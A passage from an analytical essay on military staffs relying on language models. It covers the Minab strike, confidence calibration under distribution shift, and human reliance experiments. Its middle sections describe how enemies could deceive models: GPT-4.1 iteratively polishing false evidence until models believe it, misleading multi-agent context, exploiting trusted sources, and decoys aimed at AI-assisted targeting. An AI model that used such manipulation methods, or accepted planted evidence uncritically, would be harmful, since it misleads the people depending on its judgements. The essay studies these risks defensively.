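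Other accounts attribute little or none of the error to AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a kind of human error common in war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021.

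Software can still make an old kind of error more frequent. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies current military tasks can make this happen faster. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that pace, few people will have had time to compare old photographs with new ones.

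The United States has published no official finding on the strike on the Iranian girls' school. The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, and AP (2026) found no final accounting of what happened. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Our knowledge of the investigation therefore comes from officials speaking to the press, and they disagree about how much the software mattered.

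No one has established that a language model played any part in the strike. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and did not directly create targets, but that describes Claude's general use in the war, not its use in the strike on this school. Minab is reasonable evidence that an outdated record can go uncorrected through a modern targeting process, and weaker evidence that officers expected software to catch it. It is not evidence of how often language models make such errors.

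The case does suggest a limit to what better reasoning can fix. A much stronger model reading the main database would still have had no access to the analysts' note, because the note was stored elsewhere. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a different remedy, an automated cross-check against public services such as Google Maps that would pass anomalies to a person for review. Such a check would help regardless of the model's ability because it adds a second source.

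### Contradictory reports

At Minab, the conflicting records apparently sat in separate systems, so nobody could see the conflict and resolve it. A different error becomes likely when the model receives both records. Staff usually ask for a summary or a recommendation, which requires a single account, and the model may play down the disagreement to provide one.

In the earlier example, two patrols disagree over whether the tank brigade is in a wood or at a railhead. The model might use one report and leave out the other, which an officer could notice from the citations. Or it might write that "elements of the brigade have begun moving to the railhead", which neither patrol reported. This error is harder to catch because it reads like careful judgement and cites both reports. An officer would have to open them to find the conflict, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never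 opened a source. None of the model tests discussed here supplied conflicting reports, so both errors are inferences.

One way to look for a hidden conflict is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested this on nine small open models and five sets of maths and general-knowledge questions, drawing 100 extra answers to each question. It compared agreement among the answers with the models' own stated confidence, scoring each measure by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Agreement scored 84% and stated confidence scored 64%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

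For these models, agreement among repeated answers was a much better guide to whether an answer was right than the confidence percentage the model printed. Repeating the question might also expose a conflict between reports, if some answers put the brigade in the wood and others put it at the railhead. But Zollo and colleagues warn that a model can be consistently wrong. If it always prefers the longer report or the one it reads last, even a hundred answers will agree and hide the conflict. Repetition also fails to reveal stale data, because every answer draws on the same old record. Asking again is most useful for catching the occasional slips that Kelly and colleagues found.

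### What happens to stated confidence

Many models can state their confidence in an answer as a percentage, and officers may hope that this figure falls when conditions get worse. Three tests from 2026 examined this by measuring calibration under distribution shift, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy when the kind of question changes. To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average those gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

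In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on maths problems with numerical answers, then tested them on new maths problems and three other question sets. GPQA contains hard multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that these models nearly always got wrong. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Finlay and colleagues trained one version only to give right answers, and the other, CALIBER, to state its confidence accurately as well. "Separation" is the ranking score that Zollo and colleagues used, where 50% is no better than chance.

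| Questions | Share right, ordinary / CALIBER | Calibration error in points, ordinary / CALIBER | Separation, ordinary / CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (as in training) | 83% / 82% | 16 / 2 | 53% / 80% |
| GPQA | 60% / 58% | 40 / 3 | 50% / 73% |
| TriviaQA | 57% / 57% | 42 / 11 | 51% / 86% |
| SimpleQA | 5% / 5% | 94 / 40 | 51% / 67% |

The ordinary version's calibration error rises from 16 points to 94 when the questions are unfamiliar. The figures fit a model that stated about 99% confidence on all four sets while its share of right answers fell. Its confidence was already almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar questions, but few people would have noticed because five in six of those answers were right.

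The CALIBER version's stated confidence was close to its actual accuracy for maths and science, 11 points off for general knowledge and 40 points off for SimpleQA, where its confidence averaged about 45% but only 5% of its answers were right. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones on every question set, and did so better for general knowledge than for maths. This resembles the invented case in which errors increase but the cue keeps working.

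CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the question, and training rewards estimates close to its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, calibration error on general knowledge rose from 11 points to 26. A model's behavior in unfamiliar conditions can therefore depend on training details that its users never see.

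A staff can't retrain its model, but it might try to correct the model's percentages. If officers find in exercises that "90%" means about 80%, they could subtract ten points. Engineers use a similar correction called temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above one makes the model less confident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without correction, the version of Llama-3.1 tested had a calibration error of 18 points. Choosing the constant using the same kind of multiple-choice questions as in the test reduced the error to 2 points, but choosing it using general questions of another kind raised the error to 25. Constants chosen using the general questions also made calibration worse in one of the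 other three models and better in the remaining two.

Zollo and colleagues trained a correction to models' confidence, based on how often a model's answers agreed, then applied it to other languages and subjects. The fuller version held up fairly well, with an average calibration error of 11 points, compared with 24 for the models' own stated confidence. A simpler version, which only rescaled the probabilities of the words in the answer, worked well on familiar questions. But when it was moved between two sets of maths problems, its error was 14 points, compared with 10 for the uncorrected probabilities. A correction that a staff works out in exercises may therefore help or do harm in war.

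The models in these three tests have between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters and are far less capable than the best available in late 2026. A frontier model would get many more of the questions right, so the sizes of these errors probably don't carry over to one. But higher accuracy makes a useless confidence score harder to notice. If a model is right 97% of the time in an exercise and gives every answer a confidence score of 99%, its calibration error is only two points, but the score doesn't help users find the 3% of answers that are wrong.

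## What does a deceiving enemy add?

Cloud, jamming and broken radios cause unplanned errors in a staff's reports. Some suggest that the tank brigade has left its assembly area and others that it has stayed, and many leave traces, such as a gap in the record or two conflicting accounts. An enemy can instead supply deceptive evidence, meaning reports or signals made to lead an observer to a false conclusion. It can make every piece support the same false conclusion and leave no gap in the record.

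Suppose the brigade again leaves by rail at night, but this time its commander sets up inflatable tanks in the assembly area, keeps a few radios transmitting there, and sends supply trucks in each morning as before. The brigade has never left this way, but the reports look like those of any other morning, so an officer who watches for unfamiliar input will see none.

Deception makes the rule about trusting two independent reports much less reliable. Suppose (with invented numbers) that once the brigade has gone, a drone crew and a radio listening post each wrongly report it present one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the decoys and the radios instead fool both at once four times in five, both are wrong about 80% of the time, even though the model's answer cites honest reports from two different kinds of sensor.

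### Making an enemy certain and wrong

Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, built a theory of deception from battles fought between 1914 and 1968. Whaley treats surprise as the victim's wrong choice among the plans the enemy might be following. If the attacker has one obvious objective, the defender is unlikely to choose wrongly. A second plausible objective helps the attacker a great deal, but each further one adds less, and a long list at best leaves the defender unsure. Whaley argues that the deceiver should aim higher and make the victim "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". The best deception makes the true plan look implausible in light of the victim's experience, and the false plan look plausible.

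Confusion and false certainty should affect a language model's wording in opposite ways. An enemy who only spreads confusion sends conflicting reports, and if the model hedges when reports conflict, its hedging warns the officer. If the enemy instead achieves Whaley's higher aim of false certainty, the reports agree and the same model answers without hedging, as in the invented war where the cue reversed.

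Magruder's principle, a related idea in US deception doctrine, is that it is generally easier to strengthen an enemy's existing belief than to change it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched a small force about to make it look large to a Union commander who already thought he was outnumbered. Whaley describes how the British, though masters of deception in the Second World War, feared a German invasion so much that a flimsy German pretence kept them expecting it for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it.

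An enemy could strengthen two sets of beliefs held by a staff that uses a language model. The first is about the enemy, such as the belief that the brigade moves by road. The second is about the model, such as the belief that its answers are sound when they cite two reports. Exercises build both sets, and the decoys in the assembly area give the staff no reason to doubt either.

Whaley also concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, even when their victims are skilled at deception themselves. That probably overstates their success, because Whaley reports having come to look for deception, as a rule of thumb, wherever a source mentioned surprise. This method would tend to miss deceptions that surprised no one.

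### Evidence polished until it passes

The fullest test of deceptive evidence on language models, MISBELIEF, uses civilian news. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built it from real articles in eight fields, including health, technology and sport. They used GPT-4.1 to turn the articles into false claims that were easy, medium or hard to detect. Easy claims contradict known facts outright. Hard ones stay close to the article but shift its logic or leave out something important. There are 200 claims at each level in each field, or 4,800 in all.

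GPT-4.1 then wrote evidence for each claim in three roles. The planner drafted supporting material, the reviewer looked for conflicts with widely known facts that might reveal the lie to a careful reader, and the refiner rewrote the draft to remove those conflicts while keeping the false conclusion. The reviewing and refining could repeat for several rounds. Human experts judged 89.5% of the resulting evidence credible.

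Wan and colleagues asked seven models how credible each claim was, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Qwen-turbo counts twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average scores for the hard claims, all of which were false, so a lower score is better.

| Model | No evidence | First draft | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
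| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

Across all the models and all three levels of difficulty, the refined evidence raised belief in false claims by an average of 93%. Percentages slightly overstate the deceiver's success on a scale that starts at 1. On the easy claims, GPT-5's score more than doubled, from 1.19 to 2.86, but still indicated disbelief. On the hard claims, it rose from 1.94 to 3.91, moving from disbelief to belief. A single piece of refined evidence raised GPT-5's belief by 85%.

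The first drafts of the fakes had almost no effect, and they made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical, but one round of rewriting overcame that resistance in every model tested. If exercise scriptwriters have little time and plant crude fakes, the staff may see its model reject them and conclude that it is hard to fool.

The false evidence also changed the models' advice. Wan and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-72B 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, before and after showing them the false evidence. GPT-5 changed 29% of its suggestions and Qwen2.5-72B changed 37.6%, and GPT-5 often replaced cautious advice with riskier advice. Similarly, a deceived model might advise a commander to commit the reserve now instead of waiting for confirmation.

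The models did not obviously reason badly, since experts also found the evidence credible. A model that receives several credible reports and cannot investigate further should give them some weight, and one that ignored them would be useless for reading intelligence. The danger is that a user may take the score as a judgement about the world, when it mostly reflects how the supplied reports read.

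### When the model already knows the answer

Misleading context can change a model's answers even on facts it seems to have learned well. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested Qwen3-30B, an open model, on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Agreement among repeated answers was the measure that worked best in Zollo and colleagues' tests, and by that measure these were the safest answers available. After the researchers added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always correctly named the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched after reading other AI agents agree on a different Brazilian.

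Xu and colleagues looked for a better warning sign in what they call the neighbourhood of a fact, which is the set of related facts that someone who really knew it would also know. They asked about eight neighbouring facts per question on average. Their score multiplies the share of right answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

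If a model always gets the main question right, and gets two neighbours right every time and two others half the time, the score is (1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 0.71. Repeating only the main question would have given a score of 1.

They then compared the top and bottom 35% of questions on this score, using only questions that the model had answered with full consistency. When other agents gave misleading accounts, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 82% on the top group, the questions with well-known neighbourhoods, and to 71% on the bottom group. The score separates firmer from weaker knowledge, though not sharply. Accuracy fell much less than in the first trial, so the damage depends heavily on how the misleading context is arranged.

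In one version of that context, the agents discussed only true facts, but about the wrong person, and accuracy still fell, most of all where the neighbourhood was weak. A military deceiver can also mislead with true facts, such as an accurate report that fuel trucks entered the old assembly area on three mornings running.

More encouragingly, the model did markedly better when even one agent gave the right answer than when the whole group agreed on a wrong one. Asking the model to reconsider its answer also helped, cutting Qwen3-30B's loss on the weaker questions from about 29% to 16%.

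The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps a model resist false information. In MISBELIEF, Qwen-turbo's belief in false claims was 23% higher with reasoning than without it once the model had seen the refined evidence, although without evidence it was slightly lower with reasoning. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning favours a coherent story over stored facts. Xu and colleagues found that a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason held up better than the ordinary one, and that it declined to answer more often where its knowledge was weak. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues used questions whose answers the model had already learned, so it could check the false context against them as it reasoned. In MISBELIEF, GPT-4.1 had refined the evidence so that it did not conflict with what models have learned.

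If that is right, a tank brigade's position last night is closer to MISBELIEF, because no training data contains it. Xu and colleagues tested only facts that don't change with time, but a staff could borrow their method by asking about facts related to a military claim, such as where the brigade's fuel, repair vehicles and artillery are if the brigade is in the wood. The answers would come from reports, which the enemy can also fake, but it would have to fake more of them and keep them consistent.

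### Asking what the evidence is for

Wan and colleagues propose a defence in which a second model, the analyst, reads the evidence first and describes the intention it sees there, such as selective quotation, rather than checking each fact. That description then goes in front of the evidence as a warning. On the hard claims, the warning cut GPT-5's belief score from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 was the analyst. The score fell only to 3.37 when GPT-5 was its own analyst, and to 3.51 with Qwen2.5-72B. All three scores remain well above the 1.94 that GPT-5 gave before it saw any evidence.

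GPT-4.1 did best, but it had also written the false evidence, and the researchers suggest that a model may be especially good at spotting deception like its own. A military staff can't expect its analyst to be the same model the enemy uses, so the other models' smaller improvements are a better guide to what the staff could hope for.

To show that intent is detectable, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the evidence into direct support, indirect support and opposition, and it marked about 99% as support. But honest evidence also supports a conclusion, so this result shows that a model can tell which conclusion the evidence favours, not that it can tell a liar from a truthful witness. The main experiments measured only belief in false claims, so an analyst that distrusted everything would have looked successful.

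In a headquarters, that kind of analyst would cause under-reliance. A true report that the brigade has gone also supports a conclusion, and attaching a warning to it could delay the response by hours. Before adopting such a tool, a staff would want to know how much its warnings reduce belief in true reports.

### Deception in exercises, doctrine and combat

None of these models was given battlefield reports. The military evidence is closer to that setting but includes far fewer measurements. The clearest account is of an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* reports that the Blue force fired on what it took to be Red's artillery and seemed to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns, exercise control stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than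 half of its fire units. The Red commander explained that decoy guns and false signatures had fooled Blue's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting, and that Blue had revealed its positions by firing.

This is the winner's account of a scripted event. It mentions no language model, and it doesn't show how much the AI contributed, since decoy guns fooled human gunners long before software helped them aim. It is still decent evidence that Chinese units practise deceiving AI-assisted opponents.

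The People's Liberation Army writes openly about attacking an enemy's AI, which it calls "counter-AI warfare". It describes three targets: the data the AI receives, the algorithms that process the data, and the computing power they run on. Its newspaper, PLA Daily, argued that the most reliable method is to attack all three at once. The same literature warns China's own commanders against depending on AI and recommends that they practise overruling it. These articles are evidence of intent, but not of whether such attacks work on a modern language model.

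In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls taking part in a deception in combat. On the night of 5 January 2025, Ukrainians in a command post at Pokrovsk did not know who held a trench that their men were due to occupy the next day. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help on a radio channel that the Russians were known to monitor. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to search the trench with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner. The Ukrainians learned from this that the Russians held the trench.

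The false call fooled people, or at least made them act. Maurin argues that modern deception should also target the automated chain that detects and classifies objects, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". That admission makes the account more credible, but Maurin founded a company that makes decoys, so the wider case should be treated with some caution.

### Can an enemy aim at the cues themselves?

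An enemy who fools the model makes it give wrong answers, and a more capable enemy would also make those answers look like the ones a staff has learned to trust. The argument that this is possible assumes the enemy can guess which signs the staff trusts, rehearse on similar models, and shape what the staff's own model reads.

Guessing which signs people trust is probably the easiest part of deceiving them. The civilians in Kim and colleagues' study trusted explanations and citations, and an enemy can read that study too. Armies also publish how they collect intelligence. In *Like Moths to a False Flame*, Dolan (2025), a US Army captain who trains intelligence staffs, works backwards from published accounts of Russian and Chinese methods. Their listening units find a command post by its radio emissions, a drone confirms it, and artillery fires. Dolan therefore advises building false command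 posts that look real to both the listening units and the drone, so that they meet the enemy's rule for confirming a target. This is advice, not a test result. An enemy would find it harder to learn a private rule, such as one section's habit of distrusting answers with a single source, but many staffs will independently adopt the same obvious rules.

An enemy can also anticipate that a model will rely on sources it trusts. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this trust in Werewolf, a party game in which hidden "wolves" try to pass as villagers. They took 1,224 accusations from games between AI players and measured how much each one changed an observing model's suspicion of the accused, on a scale from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). When the model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion rose by an average of 0.94 points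 if the accuser was on the villagers' side and 0.96 if the accuser was on the wolves' side, across 40 versions of open models with up to 120 billion parameters. The larger models resisted accusations from wolves they already distrusted, so size seems to help a model use its existing suspicion, but a source it trusts can still mislead it. The test left out frontier systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which may do better.

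An enemy could earn that trust in wartime by letting a channel carry true reports for weeks before using it for one important lie. But Whaley points out that a planner who tampers with a trusted channel too often destroys its credibility, and that governments need their broadcasts for other things.

The case for rehearsal rests mostly on MISBELIEF. GPT-4.1 wrote and reviewed all the evidence, which swayed models from other companies as well as GPT-5, a stronger model from the same company. A deceiver may therefore not need a copy of its target. But those models received a claim and its evidence in one simple request. A military system has its own instructions, databases and search tools, so a lie that fools a bare model may not fool the whole system. Rehearsed tricks also become less effective over time. Maurin notes that a decoy may work on first exposure, but that a classifier trained on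 confirmed examples will label a known fake.

The hardest condition for an enemy to meet in war is control over what the model reads. Wan and colleagues gave polished text directly to each model, but an enemy usually has to act on the world, and sensors, analysts and report forms stand between its decoys and the model. These intermediaries may lose the detail that made the deception persuasive, but they may also lose detail that would expose it. A drone operator who reports only "tanks present", for example, leaves out how stiffly those tanks sat in the wind. Generative AI makes some inputs easier to fake. Corn's *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* describes its growing use to imitate messages, voices and the signatures that sensors look for, in order to deceive machines as well as people. But an enemy can't easily forge the readings of a sensor it doesn't know about.

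Even if all three premises hold, the staff's cues will fail only if the wrong answers also look right. MISBELIEF partly supports this, because a belief score is a statement of confidence, and it rose on false claims. To know how well confidence still separated true claims from false ones, we would need scores for true claims under the same conditions.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested how well models held to their answers while someone argued against them over several rounds. Asking for a confidence score, the figure staffs are most likely to request, made the models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, though two of the smaller models often became more resistant. When a model changed its answer, its confidence had fallen gradually over the rounds. A staff that recorded the score each time new reports arrived might notice such a decline,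 unless the enemy's reports agreed with the model's existing answer, as Magruder's principle predicts they would.

### What limits the deceiver

The usual defence is to add independent sources, and it is a good one. In the example above, the decoys fooled the drone crew and the listening post together 80% of the time. A second drone adds little, because the same inflatable tanks will probably fool it too. But if a railway worker also reports to the staff, and misses the departure one time in five whatever happens in the wood, the chance that all three sources are wrong falls to 16% (0.8 × 0.2). The value of an extra source depends on whether the enemy's plan covered it, and an officer can't learn that from the number of citations under an answer.

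The railway worker's report is also useful only if someone sees it. Xu and colleagues' result with the single truthful agent suggests that one dissenting voice can steady a model. But in *WARBENCH*, a military test, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945 and, in one condition, added conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The models tended to follow one account and ignore the conflict. A model's summary may therefore omit the report that exposes the deception, even when the staff has received it.

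Secrecy also helps. If the enemy doesn't know which model a staff uses, what data the model reads or which answers officers check, it has to guess. But Whaley doubted that large operations can stay secret for long, and thought that a good deceiver exploits leaks instead of fearing them. A staff also reveals something whenever it acts. Dolan says that a deception's success shows in what its target does, and Maurin had an answer within two minutes. The deceiver can often see quickly whether a lie has worked, while the staff that believed it may not find out for days. The enemy may therefore learn which cues the staff trusts faster than the staff learns that those cues have failed.

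Checking carries its own risks. The Russians at Pokrovsk sensibly sent men to look at the trench, but this showed the Ukrainians who held it. Dolan recommends placing air defences near false command posts to shoot down the drones sent to confirm them. When a staff doubts its model's answer, a satellite image or an intercepted message may be a safer check than a patrol, even if it takes longer.

Whaley also noticed that intelligence analysts worked hard to identify dummy tanks and false camps, then deleted them from the map to show only real forces. He suggested plotting the fakes as well, because their pattern might show what the enemy wanted its opponent to believe. A language model could easily keep such a record, provided that nobody has removed the fakes from the reports before the model receives them.

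## Do people notice when a model has left familiar ground?

A model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases do less harm if its users grow warier when those cases arise. An officer who realises that the staff has never tried the model under radio silence can ask for another report before acting on the model's answer. But wariness alone isn't enough, because an officer who starts rejecting every answer will also reject correct ones.

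The direct evidence comes from experiments with civilians, nearly all of which used predictors much simpler than a language model. The results are mixed, partly because people behaved differently from task to task, and partly because agreement with a model is a poor measure of whether people noticed that it had left familiar ground.

### Young defendants and short biographies

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) gave people three tasks. In two, participants read a profile of an American defendant, including age and prior arrests, and predicted either whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. A simple model that adds up a weight for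 each feature or word also made a prediction in every case.

To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers kept part of the data out of each model's training. The training data for the two defendant models included no one under 25 or 26, and the profession model's included no biography shorter than 281 characters. For each task, 1,296 US crowdworkers each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. They worked in six groups, three of which saw the model's predictions while judging. The table shows how often the model was right on its own and how often people were right in the group that had no help.

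| Task | Unfamiliar cases | Model right, familiar / unfamiliar | Unaided people right, familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | Under 25 | 68% / 55% | 61% / 56% |
| Reoffending | Under 26 | 66% / 56% | 60% / 55% |
| Profession | Under 281 characters | 84% / 77% | 64% / 68% |

In the defendant tasks, people agreed with the model roughly ten percentage points less often when the defendant was young. In the pretrial task, they agreed less with its wrong predictions, and Liu and colleagues think this suggests that people can recognise when a model is more likely to be wrong. However, five of the six groups also agreed less with its correct predictions. With biographies, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the unfamiliar cases, by less than four percentage points. This was mainly because they agreed more with its correct predictions. In the groups that saw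 the model's advice, agreement with wrong predictions hardly changed.

The pretrial result may not show that people distrusted the model's advice about young defendants, because the group that never saw a prediction also agreed less with the model's wrong answers about them. That group's own opinions happened to match the model's mistakes less often. In the reoffending task, overall agreement fell clearly in only one of the three groups that saw predictions. The biography result needs the same caution, because unaided people did better on short biographies than on long ones, so more of their answers would have matched the model's right answers anyway.

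The model's wrong predictions still influenced people when cases were unlike its training data. On such pretrial cases and biographies, people who saw the wrong predictions gave the same wrong answers more often than people who had no help. Some participants could also change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and see how the prediction changed. In the defendant tasks, these participants found the model's help more useful than people with a fixed display did, but in all three tasks they were no less likely to agree with its mistakes.

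Another experiment, reported in *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), points to the more worrying result. It studied reliance under covariate shift, a kind of distribution shift in which the mix of cases changes. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes as surprising its finding that people relied on the model more on the unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse. Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite.

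### The same correction for every case

A model's advice is often a number that a person can adjust, such as an estimate of tomorrow's fuel use. Suppose a model learned from marches on dry roads, and its estimates are 5% too low there but 40% too low in deep mud (these figures are invented). A logistics officer who adds 20% every time has noticed that the model errs, but the adjusted estimate is too high on dry roads and too low in mud.

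*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which participants adjusted an algorithm's predictions. Some cases were familiar, meaning they resembled the algorithm's training data, and others were unfamiliar and needed larger adjustments. Participants who saw both kinds adjusted them too similarly. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

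People who saw only unfamiliar cases did much better than people who saw both familiar and unfamiliar ones, so the difficulty lay largely in telling the cases apart and switching between them. If this carries over to a headquarters, staff may judge better in a war where everything is unfamiliar than in one where most days resemble the exercise and a few don't. The second kind of war seems more likely, because basic conditions such as the need for fuel and the layout of most roads stay the same.

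A second experiment added two kinds of message. A warning told participants when a case had feature values outside the usual range, and it cut their distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%. An endorsement told them when a case was typical, and it cut the distance by 28%. Both together cut it by 49%. If percentages from the two separate experiments can be combined, the two messages would remove most of the error added by mixing the two kinds of case. For example, a person who would be 10 units off when facing only one kind of case would be roughly 24 to 28 units off with a mixture, and 12 to 14 units off with a mixture and both messages.

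Any such warning needs a boundary, but a model doesn't suddenly become useless just beyond it. If a model was trained on temperatures down to −10°C, an officer who takes a warning at −11°C too seriously might correct its output too much. In a third experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested "fringeliers", their term for cases only marginally outside the range of the training data, and found that the messages still helped.

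### When the user is surprised as well

In these experiments, the cases were unfamiliar to the model but not necessarily surprising to the person, whereas a surprise attack is both. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) report three experiments on how people react to an unexpected suggestion from an AI system whose reasoning they can't see. People reacted differently depending on whether events had matched their expectations.

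When events went as expected, people tended to dismiss a suggestion that contradicted their view, and often assumed that the system was malfunctioning. When something unexpected had already disrupted their understanding of the situation, they stopped working on the original problem and tried to make sense of the suggestion instead, ignoring other cues. IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary from di Prisco's business school, adds that people who could not explain the suggestion were more likely to accept it blindly, especially when it was clearly wrong or absurd. They assumed that they were the ones who had misunderstood.

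This result weakens the hope that people will notice a model's gross errors. For example, a model might place a brigade that vanished overnight on the far side of a river with no bridge. The section would ordinarily dismiss that answer, but an officer whose own estimate has just proved wrong may start looking for a bridge missing from the map. Sometimes that search would be justified, since the enemy may have a new bridging vehicle, but the officer would spend the first hour of the surprise trying to explain the model's answer instead of working out where the brigade went. The third experiment gave some evidence that this habit can lower performance, though the research was about workplaces, not military headquarters.

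Professional knowledge might be a stronger defence, and the closest test of this comes from nursing. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes marking the relevant vital signs, or with both. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were at their best and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

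The algorithm got some cases badly wrong that nurses without AI handled easily. Misleading predictions led participants to mistake routine emergencies for non-emergencies, and vice versa. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even though the notes clearly showed the relevant vital signs. Seeing the prediction seemed to change how participants assessed the patients. Morey and colleagues found no sign that participants were lazy or consciously handed over the decision.

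Nearly all the participants were students, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people with twenty years on a ward. But Morey and colleagues add that, across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI system's mistakes. A related paper, *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, pools nine data points from three randomised experiments with 3,502 people and finds that reliance rises only modestly as AI gets more accurate. If reliance also falls only modestly as accuracy drops, people will go on trusting a model that has become much worse. This is an inference, because the paper is a simulation and compares levels of accuracy, not the same model before and after a shift.

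### What confidence displays do

Showing a model's confidence in each answer could help people judge when to be careful, provided that the model is more confident when it is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't. They had 184 people answer 20 hard logic puzzles, then showed them advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and let them change their answers. The advice came from a script and was right half the time. For eight puzzles the label fitted, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. For seven it was reversed, and for the other five it was medium.

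Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points where the labels fitted, but by 2 points where they were reversed. Wrong advice led more people to abandon a right answer when it was confident than when it was hesitant.

The larger effect was on right advice with low confidence. People who had started with a wrong answer rejected right advice 0.53 times as often as they accepted it when it was shown with high confidence, and 5.96 times as often when it was shown with low confidence. Low-confidence labels on right answers therefore made people refuse help they needed. This resembles the invented war in which the cue reverses, where under-reliance could harm a staff as much as over-reliance.

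Even a display that gives people good reason to doubt a model can fail to make them careful. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) showed people the spread of possible outcomes that a model predicted. They moved closer to the model's prediction whether the spread was narrow or wide, as though the extra detail reassured them. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people followed wrong recommendations on tasks they would otherwise have done correctly, even when the display included information that should have made them suspicious. Other information, such as details of the training data, made them follow both right and wrong recommendations.

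A result from health applications is more hopeful. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, measured how far each case lay from a model's training data and turned that distance into a confidence score. Users relied on results with high scores when making a medical decision and disregarded those with low scores. The score may have worked because it was simple and the response to a low score was obvious: ignore the result.

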